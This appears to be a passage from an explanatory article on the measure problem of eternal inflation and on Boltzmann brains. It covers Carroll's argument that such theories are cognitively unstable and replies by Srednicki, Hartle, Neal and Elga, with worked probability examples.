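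The supply from D matters because, without it, F runs out when it decays faster than I does. Nearly all of I then lies in old bubbles, and the ratio of brains to ordinary observers grows without limit. But D can also produce brains, and it has far more volume in which to do so. Ordinary observers outnumber those brains only if D makes them more slowly than it jumps up to F. A vacuum with as little energy as ours makes such a jump at a rate of around e^(−10^122), which is much slower than the rate at which brains form. De Simone and colleagues conclude that D probably has to be a vacuum in which nothing as complex as a brain can exist.

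Other vacua have to meet the condition too, unless their share of the volume is negligible. If even one vacuum with a larger share fails, it could produce enough Boltzmann brains to vastly outnumber all the ordinary observers in the multiverse. Linde and Noorbala (2010), in *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation*, note that a fairly broad class of string theory vacua may meet the condition, while nobody knows whether the rest do. If 100 unexplored vacua each had an independent one-in-two chance of meeting it, the chance that all of them did would be about 1 in 10^30.

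### Too young or too old

Proper time and scale-factor time belong to a single family of clocks. Linde and Noorbala label the members with a number β. In one unit of time on clock β, a region with expansion rate H grows in volume by a factor of

e^(3H^β).

Setting β to 1 gives proper time, and setting it to 0 gives scale-factor time. The table compares a fast-expanding region (H = 10) with a slowly expanding one (H = 1).

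| β | Growth of the fast region | Growth of the slow region | Typical observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e^30 | e^3 | Too young, in hot surroundings |
| 0 | e^3 | e^3 | Ordinary, if vacua decay fast enough |
| −1 | e^0.3 | e^3 | Boltzmann brains in cold, empty space |

Any positive β gives more weight to regions that spend longer at high energy, which leads to the youngness paradox, while any negative β gives more weight to slow expansion and therefore to old, empty space. Only β = 0 avoids both problems, and it must equal 0 with what Linde and Noorbala call "incredible precision". They remark that an optimist may take this as a sign that the scale-factor cutoff is special. A pessimist may answer that predictions should not depend so strongly on the choice of clock.

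### A single path, or a separate clock for each event

The causal diamond measure follows one freely falling path through a vacuum, from the start of the hot phase until the path leaves that vacuum, and uses no common clock. It counts only events that can receive a signal from the start of the path and send one to its end. This region, the causal diamond, is finite because light from beyond the horizon never reaches the path. To compare vacua, the measure multiplies how often such a path enters each vacuum by the entropy produced inside the diamond, a proxy for the number of observers.

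A causal diamond covers roughly one horizon volume for as long as the vacuum lasts, so the expected number of Boltzmann brains in it is the rate at which they form divided by the rate at which the vacuum decays. This is much like the result for the scale-factor cutoff, and the same kind of condition applies. Bousso and colleagues reported in 2007 that the causal diamond predicted the size of the cosmological constant better than any rival.

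Its weakness is that its results depend on how the multiverse began. Linde and Noorbala note that the measure agrees closely with the scale-factor cutoff under many assumptions about that beginning. But it has a severe Boltzmann brain problem under the Hartle–Hawking proposal, a well-known theory of the universe's initial quantum state. De Simone and colleagues find this dependence unattractive, since an eternally inflating universe otherwise loses all trace of how it began.

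The stationary measure uses the same clock but restarts it for each kind of event. Linde and colleagues observe that the numbers of all kinds of pocket eventually grow at the same exponential rate, though some kinds reach this steady growth later than others. Comparing them at a single clock time favors the kinds that reached it earlier, so the stationary measure compares each kind at the same time after its own steady growth began. Universes that are 13.7 billion years old reach steady growth 0.7 billion years later than those that are 13 billion years old, and restarting the clock exactly cancels the factor of e^(10^60) by which the single clock time had reduced their count. A mild preference for cooler universes remains, since halving the temperature makes a universe count about eight times as much.

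Under this measure, an endless future does not give Boltzmann brains more weight, because a vacuum's weight stops increasing once growth is steady. They are most likely to form early, while the universe is at about room temperature. Even then, Linde and colleagues estimate that the ratio of Boltzmann brains to ordinary observers in our kind of vacuum is below e^(−10^40). This result does not require our vacuum to decay at any particular rate.

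Restarting the clocks requires deciding what counts as a separate kind of event. Bousso and colleagues tried several ways of modifying the proper-time cutoff, including extensions of an idea of Linde's, and 2.7 degrees remained an extremely unusual temperature in all of them. Linde and colleagues answer such objections by giving every distinguishable history of a region its own clock and averaging over histories only at the end.

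The measure also gives more weight to pockets that inflate for a very long time before their hot phase. De Simone and colleagues argue that we should then see extreme values for the strength of gravity and for the unevenness of matter in the early universe, but both seem to lie in the middle of the range that permits life. Pocket-based measures have the same problem. Linde and colleagues reply that nobody yet knows whether the problem is real, because it depends on what kinds of inflation string theory allows.

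### Olum's cards

Every measure proposed so far has some defect, and *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?* (Olum, 2012) gives a reason to doubt that a better one will turn up. Olum asks only two things of a measure. First, your probabilities should not change if you learn nothing new and nobody in your position could have died or come into existence in the meantime. Second, if two indistinguishable observers meet, they should agree on the chances of anything they can both observe.

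Olum imagines a machine that produces three observers every hour, forever. One of each three has a blue card in their pocket and the other two have red cards, but none of them has looked. The three share a living room, where they can talk. They know that exactly one of them has a blue card and that nothing else distinguishes them, so the measure must give each a 1/3 probability of having it.

The doors then close, and the machine silently moves the bedrooms into two-room apartments, each with one blue observer and one red. Every red observer can be paired with a blue one because the supply of blue observers is infinite. The two red observers from hour 1 join the blue ones from hours 1 and 2, the two from hour 2 join the blue ones from hours 3 and 4, and so on. Time runs more slowly for red observers who have to wait, so everyone's clock reads 12:30 when the doors reopen.

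They all knew the plan from the beginning, so they learn nothing when the doors open, and the probability of a blue card must still be 1/3. But each apartment now holds two indistinguishable people and exactly one blue card, so the probability must also be 1/2, and no measure can satisfy both requirements.

A cutoff at a fixed time on the machine's own clock gives 1/3 before the doors open and 1/2 afterwards, because it leaves out red observers whose partners don't exist yet. A cutoff based on the time each observer has experienced gives 1/3 throughout, but it counts some observers while excluding the people they are talking to.

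One response is to treat the cutoff as a real end of time, which makes the universe finite. Olum sees no independent reason to believe in such an end. Alan Guth and Vitaly Vanchurin instead allow probabilities to change merely because time has passed, which Olum argues leads to bizarre situations.

His proof applies only to the card machine and similar models, so it doesn't rule out a measure for every kind of eternal inflation. In simple cases, pocket-based measures meet both requirements because their cutoff never passes through anyone's life. But they do this by including each pocket's whole future, which is where the Boltzmann brains are. They also stop working when bubbles collide, which bubbles generally do.

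### Evidence or convenience

Nobody can visit other pocket universes to check a measure, so Bousso and colleagues suggest judging measures like any other scientific theory, by whether they are simple, general, well defined and consistent with observation, and discarding those that fail. If we are typical observers, the proper-time cutoff is inconsistent with observation because it predicts the wrong temperature for the background radiation.

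The case against measures that favour Boltzmann brains is less direct, since a brain could have exactly our memories and no single observation can rule out that we are such brains. De Simone and colleagues argue that a typical brain's next observation would be incoherent, while our observations remain coherent. This argument also assumes that each of us is equally likely to be any observer with the same memories. *Realism about the external world* (2026) objects that no experiment can test such a probability in a way that different people could check. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) rejects altogether the idea that favouring Boltzmann brains counts against a measure, arguing that with a suitable prior even observers in a universe full of them would regard themselves as ordinary.

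Even if we accept the criterion, a measure that fails it is not necessarily wrong. If the scale-factor cutoff gives too many Boltzmann brains, the error may be in the measure, in the assumed vacua, or in the assumption that we are typical. More than one measure can also pass the test. The stationary measure passes, and so do the scale-factor cutoff and the causal diamond if vacua decay fast enough. Avoiding Boltzmann brains is therefore a reason to discard some measures, but only a weak reason to believe any particular one that remains.

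There is some reason to worry that physicists choose measures that suit their conclusions. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) describes a related dispute about how to weight the possible histories of a simple universe in classical physics. Supporters of inflation proposed a measure that made inflation almost certain, while sceptics proposed one that gave it a probability of 1 in 10^85.

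A test that doesn't involve Boltzmann brains would help in choosing a measure, and Linde and Noorbala offer one. In their toy model, a small change decides whether inflation is eternal. Only the stationary measure's predictions always changed smoothly between the two cases. The predictions of the proper-time and scale-factor cutoffs jumped, and those of the causal diamond changed smoothly only if the last stage of inflation was long enough. However, Linde helped invent the stationary measure, and he and Noorbala concede that a jump is not necessarily a flaw.

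### The measure problem in 2025 and 2026

Janssen wrote in June 2026 that the measure problem is unsolved, and *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) finds no consensus on a natural measure. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) still lists the youngness paradox and volume weighting among the open difficulties of inflation. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025), however, holds that most approaches lead to similar conclusions. The approaches are easier to compare in its model because every region ends up in the same vacuum.

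*Hierarchies from Landscape Probability Gradients and Critical Boundaries* (2023) uses an older proposal, the stationary measure, to study which values of the constants of nature are likely. A newer proposal, in *Bayesian Reasoning in Eternal Inflation* (2022), starts from a prior over when in the history of eternal inflation we exist, rather than counting observers. It finds that we probably exist early, long before Boltzmann brains become common. *Nonperturbative Quantum Gravity in a Closed Lorentzian Universe* (2025) draws on quantum gravity and suggests that probabilities in a closed universe may not depend on total volume.

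Other physicists question whether inflation is eternal. *Addressing the so called quantum/classical "divide" in gravitational contexts* (2025) and *Breaking Eternal Inflation* (2025) both argue that the usual argument for eternal inflation rests on mistaking quantum uncertainty for random jumps in the field that drives inflation. Boddy and colleagues drew the same distinction for Boltzmann brains in de Sitter space. Both papers also consider theories in which quantum states collapse at random. In those theories the jumps are real and inflation may be eternal, although the first paper finds a range of collapse rates for which it isn't.

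Even if inflation ended everywhere, Boltzmann brains could still outnumber ordinary observers. If dark energy is constant and brains can form in de Sitter space, our universe would end up like Carroll's universe B, with no new pocket universes to produce more ordinary observers.

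## Carroll's argument that such theories are cognitively unstable

Many cosmologists would immediately reject a theory that describes something like universe B, with far more Boltzmann brains than ordinary observers. They argue that in such a universe we would almost certainly be Boltzmann brains, and since we are not, we must live in some other kind of universe. Carroll calls this the standard argument. He accepts its conclusion but thinks the reasoning fails, and he offers a different argument.

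To state the standard argument precisely, let T_A and T_B be the theories that we live in universe A and in universe B. The data D are that we seem to be ordinary observers. Bayes's theorem gives

P(T_A | D) = P(D | T_A) P(T_A) / [P(D | T_A) P(T_A) + P(D | T_B) P(T_B)].

Carroll's own denominator omits the priors, but this slip doesn't affect the ratio between the two theories. The likelihood P(D | T) is the probability of the data if theory T is true. The standard argument sets it equal to the share of observers who are ordinary:

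P(D | T) ≈ N_OO / (N_OO + N_BB),

where N_OO is the number of ordinary observers and N_BB the number of Boltzmann brains. The likelihood is almost exactly 1 for universe A and about e^(−10^122) for universe B. With equal priors, the data favour A by a factor of e^(10^122), so B stays in contention only for someone who favoured it by a similar factor to begin with.

Suppose universe A contains 10 ordinary observers, and universe B contains 10 ordinary observers and 990 fluctuation observers. The likelihood of being an ordinary observer is 1 in A and 10/1,000, or 0.01, in B. Given equal priors, learning that one is an ordinary observer raises the credence in A to 1/1.01, or about 99%.

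This calculation assumes that we are equally likely to be any of the observers and that our experience shows we are not fluctuations. Carroll objects to both assumptions.

### Three rules for self-locating credence

The standard argument relies on a rule that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption (SSA). This rule treats each person as a random draw from some reference class of observers, such as all humans or all intelligent beings.

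As with Gott's ants, the answer can depend on the reference class. The statistician Radford Neal (2006) shows this with the Doomsday Argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is equally likely to be 10^11 or 10^14, and you are roughly the 60 billionth. If you are a random draw from all humans, that position is a thousand times less likely under the larger total, so your credence in the larger total falls from 1/2 to about 1/1,000. The result changes if the class includes extinct relatives of *Homo sapiens*, or excludes descendants with computers in their brains. Neal finds it ridiculous that a judgement about who counts as human should affect our beliefs about whether our descendants will colonize the galaxy.

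The self-indication assumption (SIA) treats our existence as evidence that there are many observers. It multiplies each theory's prior by the number of observers the theory predicts. In the small example, the priors for A and B change from 1:1 to 10:1,000. Multiplying by the likelihoods of 1 and 0.01 gives 10:10, so the two theories are equally credible again. The same happens with Carroll's full numbers. The prior is proportional to N_OO + N_BB and the likelihood is N_OO divided by that sum, so their product is proportional to N_OO, which is the same for both universes. Anyone who accepts SIA as well as SSA therefore has to give up the standard argument.

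Neal thinks the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga described in 2000, supports the combination of SSA and SIA. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and wakes on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, she wakes again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. The problem is what credence she should have, on waking, that the coin landed heads. SSA alone, as philosophers usually apply it, gives 1/2, while SSA with SIA gives 1/3.

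Suppose that at every awakening Beauty can take a bet that pays 2 dollars on tails and costs 3 dollars on heads. With a credence of 1/2, she would expect to lose 50 cents each time, so she would refuse. Yet accepting is profitable on average, because she earns 4 dollars over two awakenings if the coin lands tails and loses only 3 dollars if it lands heads.

Bostrom objects to SIA with the example of a presumptuous philosopher who compares two equally plausible theories of the cosmos. One predicts about ten trillion intelligent species and the other about ten. Under SIA, the philosopher is a trillion times more confident in the first theory before anyone has made any observations. Hardly any experiment could change this, because the chance that an experiment was fraudulent or incompetent is far greater than one in a trillion. Carroll finds the objection persuasive, so he gives universes A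 and B similar priors.

Neal replies that SIA is reasonable when the theories disagree only about how common observers are in a universe of a given size. Suppose planets like ours can form in only a tenth of the galaxy under one theory and anywhere in it under another, and nobody knows where in the galaxy the Sun is. Suppose also that a few intelligent beings live inside every star. Those in the Sun would treat the discovery of humans as evidence against the restrictive theory, by a factor of ten. We could share all our information with them, so we should agree with them, and SIA gives us the same odds. But Neal draws no clear conclusion about theories that disagree about the size of the universe. Universes A and B differ in size because B lasts much longer.

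Neal's own rule is full non-indexical conditioning (FNC). Indexical information is information about one's place in the world, such as "I am the one who saw this". Neal recommends using everything you remember, however trivial, but only as evidence that *someone* with those memories exists. The rule needs no reference class. In a universe of moderate size, it gives the same results as SSA and SIA combined, because the more observers there are, the more likely it is that one of them has your memories.

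Carroll adapts the rule to a universe with many duplicates. He narrows the class to observers with exactly your data, then treats you as equally likely to be any of them. Suppose theory A predicts one observer with your memories, an ordinary one, and theory B predicts ten, of whom one is ordinary and nine are fluctuations. Your memories favour neither theory, since both predict that someone has them, but if B is true, you are probably a fluctuation.

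| Rule | Evidence | Credence in A | Chance that you are a fluctuation if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | You are an ordinary observer | 99% | 0 |
| SSA and SIA | You are an ordinary observer | 50% | 0 |
| Carroll's version of FNC | Your exact memories | 50% | 90% |

The zeros in the table come from the evidence, not from the rules. They depend on the assumption that you already know you are ordinary, but a fluctuation with your memories would also believe it was ordinary.

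Applied literally to Carroll's universes, Neal's original rule would give a very different result, favouring universe B by a factor of roughly 10^(3 × 10^10). Neal estimates that human brains can hold about 10^(3 × 10^10) different sets of memories. Even with Carroll's upper limit of 10^124 ordinary observers, universe A would have almost no chance of producing someone with your exact memories, while universe B would be almost certain to. Neal avoids such cases at first by considering only universes too small to contain duplicates. He warns that a universe in which everything happens somewhere would also threaten our ordinary ideas about decisions and ethics.

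### The Jovians

In *Are We Typical?*, Hartle and Srednicki (2007) argue against reasoning as if we were randomly drawn from a class of different observers. They compare a theory that predicts intelligent beings in the atmosphere of Jupiter with one that predicts none. Jupiter is so large that its inhabitants would greatly outnumber us.

Carroll supposes that biochemists conclude there is a 50% chance of life on Jupiter, and that any such life would have evolved into 10^12 intelligent Jovians by now. A random intelligent being in the solar system has only about a 0.7% chance of being one of the roughly 7 billion humans if the Jovians exist, and a 100% chance if they don't. Under SSA, the fact that we are human therefore reduces our credence that Jovians exist from 50% to about 0.7%, even though nobody has sent a probe to look for them.

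Hartle and Srednicki call this mistake the selection fallacy. The factor of 0.7% would be correct if someone had picked an intelligent being at random from the whole solar system and found a human, but no one did. Some beings on Earth noticed that they exist and called themselves human. If noticing this were a random draw, Hartle and Srednicki could each notice it and multiply by 0.7% twice, which would be wrong because they belong to the same species on the same planet.

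On their view, the likelihood is the probability that the theory gives to our data, which include the number of humans. Since we have no data about Jovians, it doesn't matter how many the theory predicts.

Not everyone accepts this. In *Typicality Defended* (2007), Page argues that each theory's likelihoods should add up to 1 over all possible observations, and that such likelihoods do favour theories in which we are typical. In *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007), Garriga and Vilenkin keep the assumption that we are typical but use SIA, which they admit is controversial, to cancel the penalty against Jovians.

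Carroll's version of FNC also avoids the problem, because Jovians have different memories from ours, so our data already show that we are not Jovians. But it doesn't remove the Boltzmann brains, because universe B contains a vast number of fluctuation observers whose memories match ours exactly.

### Xerographic distributions

For observers with identical data, Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, separate two kinds of prediction. A physical theory makes third-person predictions about what the universe contains, including what each copy of our data will see next. To predict what *we* will see next, a first-person prediction, we also need the probability of being each copy. This is the xerographic distribution. If ξ_i is the probability that we are copy i, then

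P(we see q next) = Σ ξ_i × P(copy i sees q next),

where the sum runs over all the copies.

Suppose there are ten copies of us, one ordinary observer and nine fluctuations, and all of them remember seeing the cosmic background radiation. The ordinary observer will see it again, but each of the others almost certainly won't. If ξ_i, the probability that we are copy i, is 1/10 for every copy, we have about a 10% chance of seeing the radiation again. If ξ_i is 1 for the ordinary observer and 0 for the rest, the chance is about 100%. The physical theory is the same in both cases and doesn't determine which distribution is correct.

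The distribution can also affect which theory the data support. Srednicki and Hartle imagine a universe that passes through many cycles, each either red or blue. One theory holds that every cycle is red and another that only some are. Suppose there are 1,000 cycles, the second theory makes 100 of them red, each cycle has a one-in-ten chance of containing an observer, and we see red. If we assume only that we are typical of those who see red, the likelihoods of the two theories are almost exactly 1 and 1 − 0.9^100, or about 0.99997, so the data barely distinguish them. If we assume that we are typical of all observers, including those who see blue, the second theory's likelihood falls to about 0.1, and the data favour the all-red theory by ten to one.

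Because observations test only the combination of a theory and a distribution, Srednicki and Hartle think scientists should be willing to revise either. They apply this to Boltzmann brains in *The Xerographic Distribution* (2010). If we are Boltzmann brains, we can't trust the evidence that led us to the theory that predicts them. They therefore set ξ_i to 0 for every Boltzmann brain. They call this a working assumption and think scientists in every field implicitly make it when they treat records as faithful. *The Observer Strikes Back* (2015) also notes that Boltzmann brains cause no trouble if we assume we are not typical of deluded observers.

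Srednicki and Hartle argue that assuming we are ordinary observers makes a theory predictive, and that successful predictions then support the assumption. They don't claim to know that it is true. They still accept typicality for repeated laboratory experiments. In a very large universe, physicists repeat every experiment many times, and a few get badly misleading results by chance. It makes sense to assume that our own experiment is typical, since its physical circumstances are the same as those of the others.

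Carroll rejects a distribution that covers only ordinary observers because it selects them by whether their memories are true, which no observer can check. His version of FNC instead selects observers by data they can verify they have. He thinks restricting the distribution to ordinary observers amounts to choosing the answer we prefer without any evidence for it.

It would also exclude observers who are not very different from us. Some observers in Universe B would live in the aftermath of a fluctuation large enough to make a galaxy, and would work out the laws of physics more or less correctly. Others would believe in a Big Bang until the background radiation vanished from their telescopes, and then revise their theory. Carroll asks why we should be sure, before looking, that we could not be one of them. To him, such certainty looks like another version of the presumptuous philosopher problem.

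### Looking through the telescope again

Srednicki and Hartle think we can settle whether we are typical by waiting a few seconds, a test they take from Gott. If we were equally likely to be any copy, the world should have dissolved into disorder by now. It hasn't, so they reject the combination of universe B and a uniform distribution. Universe B combined with a distribution restricted to ordinary observers passes the test.

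Carroll answers this kind of test with a dialogue between two scientists, W, who worries about Boltzmann brains, and S, who is less worried. S points to his arms and legs, then to the background radiation. W replies that all of these can fluctuate into existence too. S therefore predicts that if the radiation in his telescope is a fluctuation, it will have no reason to persist. He waits a second, looks again, and finds it still there.

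W is not convinced, because in a universe that fluctuates forever, almost all the observers who *believe* they have just waited a second and looked again are also fluctuations. Suppose one ordinary observer and a million fluctuation observers remember seeing the radiation once. When they look again, the ordinary observer sees it, and almost all of the million find it gone. But the universe also produces fluctuation observers who form with the memory of a second look. One more memory makes a brain hardly any rarer, so there are about a million of these too. Among everyone who remembers seeing the radiation twice, fluctuations still outnumber the ordinary observer by about a million to one, and a third look would not change this.

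S finally objects that nothing he perceives is what he would expect if he were a random fluctuation. W answers that, in such a universe, most people who make this objection are random fluctuations.

The test works only if S may treat his earlier look as something that really happened. In that case, he made a risky prediction that came true, which is strong evidence. If his evidence is only that he now *remembers* looking, it fits any theory that contains at least one observer with that memory. The dialogue therefore shows that no series of observations can reassure someone who already doubts her memory, but not that she ought to doubt it.

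Trusting recent memory wouldn't remove the whole problem, though. In *Boltzmannian Skepticism about the Past and the Future* (2026), the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci allows people to use facts about their surroundings as evidence, including that they have hands and did not pop into existence seconds ago. This evidence rules out being a lone Boltzmann brain, but he argues that it gives no good reason to believe that there were dinosaurs or a Big Bang, because an orderly region that formed by chance could contain the same hands, room and fossils.

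### Albert's earlier version

Carroll instead uses an argument from the philosopher David Albert. He heard it from Albert at a meeting of physicists and philosophers in Minnesota and described it in a 2004 blog post, *What we know, and don't, and why*. In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, Carroll credits Albert with the term "cognitively unstable".

Albert's version doesn't require a long-lived universe. It starts from what Dogramaci calls the reversibility problem. The known laws of motion work almost equally well forwards and backwards in time. The great majority of microstates compatible with what we see now will evolve towards higher entropy, and by the same reasoning, the great majority also came from higher entropy. If every compatible microstate is equally likely, the order around us is therefore probably a recent fluctuation.

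Suppose you remember getting a sweater last Christmas, know the laws of physics in detail, and treat all compatible microstates as equally likely. Then you almost certainly never got the sweater, because there are far more ways for the memory to form out of recent disorder than out of an even more orderly past that contained the gift.

But you relied on the laws of physics to reach this conclusion. You believe those laws because you remember experiments that support them, or remember reading about them. If your memory of the sweater is worthless, so are these memories, and you no longer have a reason to accept the argument that discredited them.

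Albert's solution is to drop the assumption that all compatible microstates are equally likely and add the Past Hypothesis, that the universe began with very low entropy. If it did, a memory of a sweater is good evidence that the sweater existed. According to Carroll's post, the intended lesson is that the Past Hypothesis has the status of a law of nature. Carroll adds that in a picture he and Jennie Chen had suggested, where the universe we observe is a small part of a larger one, the hypothesis is still reasonable but only a local and contingent fact.

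This solution is not enough for universe B. The Past Hypothesis is true there, since B begins with a low-entropy Big Bang. But almost all the observers in B who share our memories form an immense time later, when the Big Bang no longer affects what they remember. To trust our memories, we must either also assume that we live soon after the Big Bang or reject universe B.

### The argument in numbered steps

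Carroll presents his argument in prose. It can be set out as follows:

1. In universe B, almost all observers with exactly our data are fluctuation observers.
2. Nothing in our data tells us which of these observers we are, so anyone who believes in universe B should be almost certain of being a fluctuation observer.
3. A fluctuation observer has no reason to trust its memories or its scientific knowledge, because they formed by chance.
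4. Our reasons for believing in universe B depend on such memories and knowledge.
5. Therefore, anyone who believes in universe B should conclude that they have no good reason to believe in it.
6. We should give a prior at or very near zero to any theory that undermines itself in this way.
7. Therefore, we should give universe B a prior at or very near zero.

Step 1 relies on physics and, if the universe is infinite, on a cosmological measure. Step 2 relies on Carroll's version of FNC, and Srednicki and Hartle would reject it. The knowledge in step 4 includes the calculation behind step 1, so someone who believes in universe B loses even the reason for thinking that it contains Boltzmann brains.

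Up to step 5, the argument concerns only whether someone could *justify* believing in universe B. Step 6 draws a conclusion about how *probable* universe B is, which doesn't follow from the earlier steps. Suppose a historian finds a letter in an archive claiming that almost every document there is a forgery. If the claim is true, the letter is probably a forgery too, so it gives her no reason to believe the claim. But the claim could still be true, so she should return to the credence she had before reading the letter. If that was one in three, she has no reason to reduce it to almost zero.

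Carroll knows that he hasn't shown universe B to be impossible. He writes that we may be fluctuations with false memories, and that no evidence could noticeably reduce our credence in this, since the evidence might also be a fluctuation. He defends the low prior by arguing that priors express how simple and reasonable a theory seems before any data come in. He thinks it unreasonable to give much credence to the idea that we have no right to give much credence to anything.

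The rule for self-locating credence determines how low the prior has to be. Under Carroll's version of FNC, our data favour neither universe, so a prior of one in a million for universe B stays at one in a million. Under Neal's original rule, the data could favour B by a factor of roughly 10^(3 × 10^10), so the prior would have to be smaller than about 1 in 10^(3 × 10^10) for universe A to remain more probable. A prior of exactly zero works under every rule, but no discovery could ever raise it, because Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood.

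Dogramaci helps to show what kind of reason could support step 6. He points out that the effect of any evidence depends on the prior, so evidence alone can't show that one prior is more rational than another. Not every coherent prior can be acceptable, though, because then a person who believes in a flat Earth could defend that belief just as well. Carroll therefore needs a principled objection to universe B, beyond the fact that giving it a low prior would remove the problem.

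### Rejecting the theory or only the delusion

Carroll could have concluded only that universe B may exist but we are not among its fluctuation observers, which is the option Srednicki and Hartle prefer. He objects that this option depends on facts we can't check, and he doubts that anyone could draw the necessary line between fluctuation observers and the rest. Plenty of people around us have wildly inaccurate memories or mistaken ideas about physics, and it would be odd to declare in advance that we could not be one of them. In a long-lived universe, there is no sharp boundary between observers fooled by freak data and observers who misread good data. Srednicki and Hartle also describe ordinary observers and Boltzmann brains as two ends of a continuum, which they divide in two only to keep the discussion simple.

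A physicist who restricts the distribution to ordinary observers can accept the standard model even if it predicts that Boltzmann brains will keep forming forever. Carroll thinks that cosmologists should respond to the same prediction by modifying the model until the problem disappears or by looking for a better theory. He regards this as useful guidance in a field with few ways to test theories of the whole universe.

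Carroll's reason for rejecting such theories is partly pragmatic. He calls the belief that we are fluctuations "no way to go through life". If a theory leaves us without reasonable confidence in science, he thinks it makes sense to reject it, "if only on pragmatic grounds". A scientist who took such a theory seriously would have no reason to trust any measurement, including those that might support a better theory.

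This is a good reason to carry on as if universe B were false, but it is not evidence against it. It also doesn't favour Carroll's solution over Srednicki and Hartle's, since science can continue under either. The case for rejecting the whole theory therefore rests on Carroll's claim that we are not entitled to assume facts about ourselves that we can't check.

His solution also rules out a whole class of universes before anyone has looked for evidence, a problem he had pointed out in the case of the presumptuous philosopher. The cases differ, though, because the inhabitants of universe B have every reason to distrust their memories, while living in a universe with a trillion times more inhabitants gives no reason to.

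## Replies to Carroll's argument

Step 6 of Carroll's argument gives a prior near zero to any theory that undermines its own evidence. In *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*, Maggiani reports two objections to this step. The philosopher Matthew Kotzen imagines a conspiracy that controls all of someone's evidence, which makes the same point as the historian's letter example. That person could never have good evidence that the conspiracy exists, but the conspiracy might still explain what she sees and deserve more than a tiny credence.

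Adam Elga's objection, from an early draft of a paper on Boltzmann brains, assumes that Carroll's rule also covers deceived minds in computer simulations. Suppose people build a machine that will create a vast number of such minds if and only if its sensors detect a nuclear war. Most observers in any future with a war would then be deceived. Carroll's rule gives such futures a prior near zero, so it seems to imply that either building the machine would prevent nuclear war or something mysterious would stop people from building it, and neither is believable.

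The published paper, *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* (Elga 2025), goes further and argues that there was no instability for a low prior to fix.

### The Labelscramble pill

Suppose you swallow a pill from a bottle that you are fairly sure contains aspirin, then read the label. It identifies the drug as Labelscramble, which makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions in place of the text on pill bottles. Neither the belief that you have taken Labelscramble nor the belief that you haven't seems stable. If you haven't taken it, you can trust what you read, so you should conclude that you have. If you have taken it, you can't trust what you read, and you have no other reason to think you took it.

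Elga answers that what you should believe depends on what you thought possible before you read the label, and he works through three versions.

In version 1, you were certain that the bottle was correctly labelled and that only Labelscramble could interfere with your sight. You could then seem to read "Labelscramble" only if you had taken it, so you should be certain that you took it. This doesn't require you to be good at reading labels, because you are hallucinating and the hallucination happens to be correct.

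In version 2, many things could have gone wrong. The bottle might contain some other hallucinogen, someone might have mislabelled it, or your eyes might be failing. If these faults were equally likely beforehand and equally likely to make you see this text, you should become almost certain that something is wrong without thinking any particular fault likely.

Version 3 adds that a mislabelled bottle always carries the label of a real drug, and that Labelscramble makes people see 100 random characters, which are nearly always gibberish. A readable label is then strong evidence that something is wrong and almost conclusive evidence that you did not take Labelscramble.

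Suppose your prior for having taken Labelscramble is 0.1% in every version. Versions 2 and 3 also have 99 other possible faults with a prior of 0.1% each, which leaves 90% for nothing being wrong. Each fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing this exact label, except that in version 3 the chance for Labelscramble is about 1 in 10^143 (100 characters, each a letter or a space). If nothing is wrong, the chance of this label is zero in version 1 and one in ten million in versions 2 and 3.

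| Version | Prior for Labelscramble | Chance of this label if you took it | Posterior for Labelscramble | Posterior that something is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1 in 10^143 | about 10^−142 | 99.9% |

In version 2, for instance, each fault contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or 10^−6. The hundred faults together contribute 10^−4, compared with 9 × 10^−8 for nothing being wrong, so each fault has a probability of about 1%.

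All three results are stable because the likelihoods already allow for the possibility that you are hallucinating. There is no later step where discovering that your eyes are unreliable would cancel the evidence.

### A human in a small universe or a brain in a large one

Elga then treats cosmology in the same way. Let E be all your evidence, including what you remember reading about cosmology. Suppose E looks like good evidence for a large universe in which, among observers with your experiences, Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers.

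If you can reasonably be confident that you are human even in a large universe, you can accept the cosmology and go on trusting your memory. The apparent instability arises only if you must divide your credence equally among all the observers you might be. You should then give almost no credence to being a human in a large universe. The main remaining possibilities are that you are a human in a small universe without Boltzmann brains, or a Boltzmann brain in a large one.

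The numbers in the next table are invented. You give each of these two hypotheses a prior of just under 50%. The remaining 0.1% covers 99 other ways of being deceived, each with a prior of 1 in 100,000. Elga's examples include an elaborate conspiracy, insanity, and being a brain that alien scientists keep in a vat.

| Case | P(E) for a human in a small universe | P(E) for a Boltzmann brain | P(E) for each other deception | Posterior: small universe | Posterior: Boltzmann brain | Posterior: other deceptions |
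|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^−20 | 10^−50 | 5 × 10^−46 | almost 100% | 10^−30 | 10^−28 |
| B | 10^−60 | 10^−50 | 5 × 10^−46 | 10^−12 | 1% | 99% |
| C | 10^−60 | 10^−50 | 10^−70 | 10^−10 | almost 100% | 2 × 10^−23 |

Case A is the one Elga takes most seriously. A human in a small universe would be unlikely to find evidence of a large one, but a randomly assembled brain would be far less likely to have exactly these experiences. You should therefore conclude that the universe is small, even though your evidence seems to suggest that it is large. The supposed loop then doesn't arise, because trusting that you are human no longer leads you back to the large universe.

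In case B, the evidence for a large universe is so strong that a human in a small one would almost never find it. Elga suspects this may be impossible. If it did happen, you should think that you were being deceived somehow, but probably not because you were a Boltzmann brain. In case C, every other kind of deception is also extremely unlikely to produce your evidence, which Elga finds implausible. You should believe that you are a Boltzmann brain only in this case, and even then the belief would be stable, because your reason for it doesn't depend on your memories being true.

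The calculation treats E as the fact that you *have* certain memories, whether or not they are accurate. According to Maggiani, Elga's earlier draft made this an explicit rule: when you have reason to doubt a faculty, your evidence is that it produced a report, not the content of the report.

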